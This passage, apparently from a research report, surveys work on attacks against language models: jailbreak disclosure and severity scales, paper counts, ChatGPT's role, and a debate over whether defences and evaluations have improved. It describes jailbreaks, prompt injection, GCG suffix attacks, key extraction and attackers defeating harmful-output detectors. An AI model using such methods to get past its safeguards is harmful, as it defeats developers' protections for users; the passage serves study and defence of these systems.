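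Anthropic also opened a separate channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks at this time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies about the same technique, but that Anthropic does not pay them.

The clearinghouse for software flaws, named Gold Eagle, started in July to coordinate scanning and decide which flaws to repair first. Moussouris questioned whether it would fix the problems that recent incidents had exposed.

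The severity scale was still a proposal on 10 November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, put forward a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match ones in Anthropic's draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for ordinary software flaws.

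The companies disagreed about how much power governments should have over testing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published in December 2026, argued that it was time for the law to require governments to test the most advanced models before release.

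## How far research and public attention moved to attacks on language models

Few people outside the field noticed when Riley Goodside and Simon Willison publicised prompt injection in September 2022. By 2026, a reported jailbreak could lead the US government to restrict a commercial product. Researchers' interest also shifted towards language models over those four years, and this is easier to measure than public interest because researchers publish their work. The available counts all show the shift, but they cover different kinds of paper, and one makes the shift look larger than it was.

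### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on GCG and on both extraction attacks against ChatGPT, used to keep a list of every paper on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the research group at Waseda University in Tokyo that has continued the list. The field produced its first thousand or so papers in about six years after Szegedy and colleagues' discovery, and another 12,000 in less than six years after that.

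The group at Waseda University uses a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to select new papers from the preprint server arXiv, and lists those that score at least 40%. It found 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about 240 a month. Carlini's list had grown by an average of about 180 a month since late 2019. These figures do not show that growth continued, because the selection method changed and the average does not show how fast Carlini's list was growing by 2025.

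Neither total separates language models from other targets. Judging by their titles, none of the 21 papers from August 2026 that scored 96% or more is about a text-only language model, though three are about models that combine text with images. Most of the others are about older targets such as object detectors and malware filters. Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection appear mainly further down the list. The classifier was trained on a collection that began years before chatbots, so papers on jailbreaks probably resemble its examples less closely, and the classifier may miss some entirely. The list is good evidence that work on older targets continued, but it cannot show how much new work went to language models.

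*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) gives a clearer sign of a shift. Silva examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Among safety papers, the combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, while the share on how models work internally fell from 56% to 33%.

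The first group grew from about six papers to about 770. But the starting percentage was calculated from only 34 papers, and the group includes much work that involves no attacker. Everything under "capability control" is alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Red teaming and adversarial robustness, the two categories closest to this report's subject, made up 549 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, about a quarter.

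The definition of safety also inflates the shift. Silva counted attacks on language models as safety research, but put attacks on image classifiers in a separate class called reliability. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots would therefore count as new to safety research. An earlier study used a broader definition that included all robustness research. It labelled 1,882 papers as safety, but Silva's first round of sorting put only 27% of them in the safety class and 31% in the reliability class.

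Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, studied only attacks on language models. They used Google's Gemini to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers published between early 2023 and April 2026, then merged different names for the same attack, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks. Attacks on a model's safety training fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first months of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

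The researchers separated these two groups by what the model does. An attack that gets a model to write malicious code belongs to the first group, and one that gets it to run the code belongs to the second. The change is therefore consistent with the spread of agents. The number of distinct attacks rose in both groups, so the change does not mean that researchers lost interest in jailbreaks.

GCG, the automated suffix attack of July 2023, appears in 376 of the papers, about 40%, under 29 names. AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, has 11 names. Counting attacks by name therefore counts some of them many times. Iyer and colleagues estimate that only about 18% of the attack mentions described something new.

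Their corpus has serious gaps. The papers come from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models and does not publish its criteria for including a paper. Only three date from the first half of 2023. When the researchers checked the references of an independent survey, they found 26 attack papers that belonged in their corpus, but only eight were there. Other papers in the corpus covered the techniques in the missing 18, which suggests that the catalogue of attacks is more complete than the collection of papers. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, but the more important limitation for this question is that their data start after ChatGPT's launch. The data can therefore show how research on language models changed, but not how many people moved into it from elsewhere.

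### Public attention to attacks

Interest in AI as a whole grew so fast that it is easily mistaken for interest in robustness. As ChatGPT gained users, almost any count of news stories or internet searches about AI would have risen even if nobody had cared about attacks.

The share of AI news stories that concern attacks is a better measure of public attention than their number. In an invented example, newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI in one month, ten of them about jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three years later they publish 10,000 in a month, 50 of them about attacks. Stories about attacks have risen fivefold, but their share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. Polls that ask about worry over AI in general can also mislead, because respondents may be thinking of jobs or schoolwork. A useful poll would ask specifically whether people fear that someone could manipulate the AI systems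 they use.

Incident databases are closer to the subject, but the number of failures reported to them depends on how many systems are in use and how closely journalists watch them. They are also more likely to record failures that people can see, such as DAN's replies, than hidden ones like EchoLeak.

The best evidence of public attention to attacks comes from separate events. The New York Times put the suffix attack on the front page of its business section in July 2023, and two weeks later more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at DEF CON. In June 2026 members of Congress asked the administration to explain its response to a jailbreak. The popularity of Willison's page on Bing Chat is weaker evidence, because much of what he collected was erratic behaviour rather than the result of an attack.

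Attacks on language models clearly reached people who would never have read about attacks on image classifiers. But the attacks that did so were among the most prominent events of the period, so they do not show how much attention attacks received in an ordinary month, or whether interest in them grew faster than interest in AI. Legislation such as the EU's AI Act is a more lasting sign of official attention.

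### How much ChatGPT's adoption explains

The table compares several counts to help test whether ChatGPT caused the shift in research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) gives the number of computer-science papers on language models each year. The figures for conference and safety papers come from Silva, and the last column gives the number of papers in which Iyer and colleagues found attacks.

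| Year | Papers at ten conferences | Safety papers among them | Papers on language models | Papers with attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 503 | – |
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 1,105 | – |
| 2021 | 8,302 | – | 1,595 | – |
| 2022 | 8,633 | – | 2,027 | – |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 3,854 | 45 |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 7,109 | 194 |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | – | 365 |

The overall growth of machine learning explains little of the rise in safety research. The ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If safety had kept its 2020 share of papers, they would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. A general rise in concern about AI's effects does not explain the rise either, since papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of the total.

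The growth of language-model research is a stronger alternative explanation. The number of papers quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, and ChatGPT, released a month before the end of 2022, can have had almost no influence on that increase. But annual growth was slowing, from 120% in 2020 to 44% in 2021 and 27% in 2022. It then jumped to 90% in 2023 and was 84% in 2024. Had it stayed at 27%, there would have been about 3,300 papers in 2024, less than half the actual number. Three annual growth rates are a weak basis for a forecast, but the trend evidently changed after 2022.

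*LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that by late 2024 language models were the subject of 75% of the papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and of over 30% of the arXiv papers it examined. When most people in a field study language models, most of its attack research will concern them too, so much of the shift may have required no new interest in attacks. That cannot explain all of it, because safety papers grew 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024, while papers on language models grew 1.8-fold. The two figures come from different collections, so the comparison is rough.

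The release of open-weight models in 2023 clearly mattered for GCG, which needs a model's gradients. But one of those models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so this other cause was partly a result of ChatGPT. The DAN prompts and Liu's attack on Bing Chat did not depend on open weights.

Cheap access through APIs, the paid services through which programs can query a model, let small teams study commercial models. For example, Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of passages of training data for $200. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 before ChatGPT, so access is a better explanation of how researchers could do this work than of why so many began in 2023.

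Money and politics probably contributed as well. Silva attributes the wider rise of AI safety partly to "political and monetary influence", but the paper counts contain no information on grants or salaries. Funding, like Vicuna, is also hard to separate from ChatGPT's influence, because ChatGPT's success may have persuaded companies and governments to pay for safety research.

The first thousand papers on Carlini's list and the work of Wallace and Goodside came before ChatGPT, so its release did not cause them. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found by November 2023. The number of papers per year had been growing since 2016, and those on adversarial attacks already formed a distinct cluster, mostly about deep neural networks in general.

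Annual paper counts are too coarse to show how much of the growth in safety research came from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and how much from the releases that soon followed. The sharpest rise in safety papers came between 2023 and 2024, which fits ChatGPT's launch because conferences publish papers months after researchers write them. The rise fits the releases of GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama 2 and GCG equally well, since all of these appeared between March and July 2023.

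Research into attacks on image classifiers could serve as a comparison group, since ChatGPT should have affected it less. Counting the papers on each target by the same method would show whether research into attacks on language models grew sharply while the rest continued as before. Carlini's list and its continuation could provide these counts if somebody sorted the entries by target.

Researchers' choice of subjects is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the dates are. Shen and colleagues collected prompts written by ChatGPT users, and Nasr and colleagues tried to extract ChatGPT's training data. There would have been little work of this kind without a popular chatbot. ChatGPT's adoption therefore probably explains why so many researchers turned to chatbots, and much of the acceleration after 2022. It does not explain the methods, many of which came from image research, and part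 of the growth would have happened anyway.

### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models left research on adversarial attacks worse off, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce little. The machine-learning conference ICML published their paper in 2026 with the subtitle *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of its four authors, Rando and Carlini, worked at Anthropic, which sells a model with some of the strongest defences, so their pessimism does not serve their employer.

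Besides lacking an agreed meaning for "harmful", the field has trouble defining what an attacker is allowed to do. In image research, an attacker could change the picture but not the classifier, since anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could just make it worse. Some researchers now try to build open-weight models that stay safe even when the attacker retrains them. Allowing retraining gives the attacker far more power and testers many more attacks to consider.

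Questions about training data have also become less clear. Researchers used to ask whether a particular picture was in the training set, and they could check by training a second network without it. A language model may have learned the plot of *Harry Potter* from the books, from reviews or from an encyclopaedia, and training a second model without the books would cost too much. Deleting knowledge was well defined when it meant removing the influence of one example, for which exact methods exist. But nobody can list the examples a developer would have to remove so that a model can't explain how to build biological weapons and is still useful to biologists.

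The problems are harder to solve partly because searching over words is less efficient than searching over pixels. Defenders also lack a fixed limit on what an attacker can change. In image research, such a limit made it possible to prove mathematically that some defences would stop every attack within it. Without one, developers of language models train them on known attacks, add classifiers or alter the prompt at random. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate how secure the resulting systems are.

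Defences are difficult to evaluate because researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether answers are harmful. If a defence's filter resembles the judge, it will block the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful, and both will miss the same harmful answers. The defence can then score well while still letting those answers through.

### Evidence that the measurements are unreliable

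The complaint about evaluation has the most support from other studies. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 papers and tested 11 models with 20 attacks and nine defences, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. It found that an attack's success rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the attack. The rate changed when an automated judge was given the same answers with a different description of the forbidden behaviour. The results also depended on which helper model wrote the attacks, and leaving out a single method could reverse the ranking of two types of attack.

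A low attack success rate did not always mean that a model was safe, because some models failed to carry out the disguised request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had with Base64. Hong and colleagues also found that adding a defence sometimes turned a harmless answer into a harmful one.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security, published at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Each paper had two reviewers, from a team of 15, who read it separately and then settled their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

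The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It was fully present in 53 papers and partly present in another nine, and none of the 62 mentioned the problem. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions that OpenAI released at different times, so another team may be unable to repeat the experiment. In 34 papers, the researchers applied their results to models they had not tested, such as larger or commercial ones.

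Evertz and colleagues then measured how much results differ between versions of a model. They gave models a secret key with instructions to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key 4.6% of the time and the next version 16.1%. Two papers that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore report different figures, and a reader might mistake the difference for the effect of a new defence.

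Open-weight models have a similar problem because people often compress them by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Heavy compression raised the attacks' success rate from 18.2% to 69.5% on CodeLlama, a programming model from Meta, but lowered it from 6.1% to 1.6% on Llama 2. Researchers cannot correct for compression with a simple rule, so they have to report exactly which version they used.

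The conclusions of the 72 papers may still be correct despite these findings. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, such as not knowing what a commercial model was trained on. About half the papers also used language models for other security work, such as finding software flaws. Papers on the security of the models themselves had fewer pitfalls on average than those on finding or repairing flaws.

The standard tests also leave out some kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique, and found that the three main public test sets covered at most six of them. None of the six test sets they examined covered attacks that waste a model's computing resources. One such attack made models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A test that checks only for harmful answers would miss this attack, although the company running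 the model would pay for the extra computation.

### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position, including that the problems look harder because researchers have begun to work on real ones. Language model researchers could have studied jailbreaks of a fixed length, as image researchers studied changes of limited size, but they chose to study realistic attacks. This objection is a good one when the aim is to protect a product. Microsoft, for example, could repair EchoLeak without a general definition of robustness. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. But they complain that papers often don't make clear whether their purpose is to expose such a weakness or to advance scientific understanding, which needs precise problems.

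Another objection is that developers might use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to give a harmful answer, and stop it. Rando and colleagues reply that later attacks defeated similar detectors for image models, and that attackers have already got past some language-model versions. More recent evidence is better for the defenders. Anthropic's 2026 system relies partly on a probe of this kind, and the company's paid testers found no universal jailbreak. This does not prove that the system is secure, but few of the image detectors faced a comparable test.

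Developers may also not need a guarantee if several imperfect layers together make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers have protected users, but object that outsiders struggle to test a complicated and partly secret system, so it may seem safer than it is. Companies can help by telling testers how the system works, as Anthropic did in its paid red teaming, but independent researchers rarely get this information.

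Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as progress. Rando and colleagues judge a defence by its worst case, and by that standard a model that an expert can still jailbreak has not improved much. The UK AI Security Institute recorded a roughly fortyfold rise in the effort an attacker needs for biological misuse, which is a large improvement if effort is the measure. It is therefore too strong to say that there has been no progress in the best-defended products. It is fair to say that there has been none on guarantees, since nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose chat model will resist every attack.

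Schwinn and colleagues, in a position paper from about the same time, largely agree about the problem but are more hopeful about solving it. They blame the slow progress of image research on researchers chasing better scores without testing carefully, and note that other researchers often broke new defences with attacks older than the defences. They fear that research on language models will repeat this.

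They also describe a check from image research that no longer works for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because he can replace the whole picture. If a defence survived such an attack, researchers knew that the test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so a defence that survives one does not show that the test was faulty.

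They propose dividing the problem into smaller ones that researchers can measure. Each test should cover one kind of harm and use open models so that anyone can repeat it. Some existing tests combine copyright with other harms in a single score, although some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. Those models get a worse robustness score for something they would do without any attack.

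Rando and colleagues recommend much the same, and argue that researchers who cannot solve a small, precise problem are unlikely to solve the general one. But a precise problem can also differ too much from the real one. Researchers can agree on the modest gains in the standard image test, but a real attacker has no reason to obey the test's limit on how much an image may be changed.
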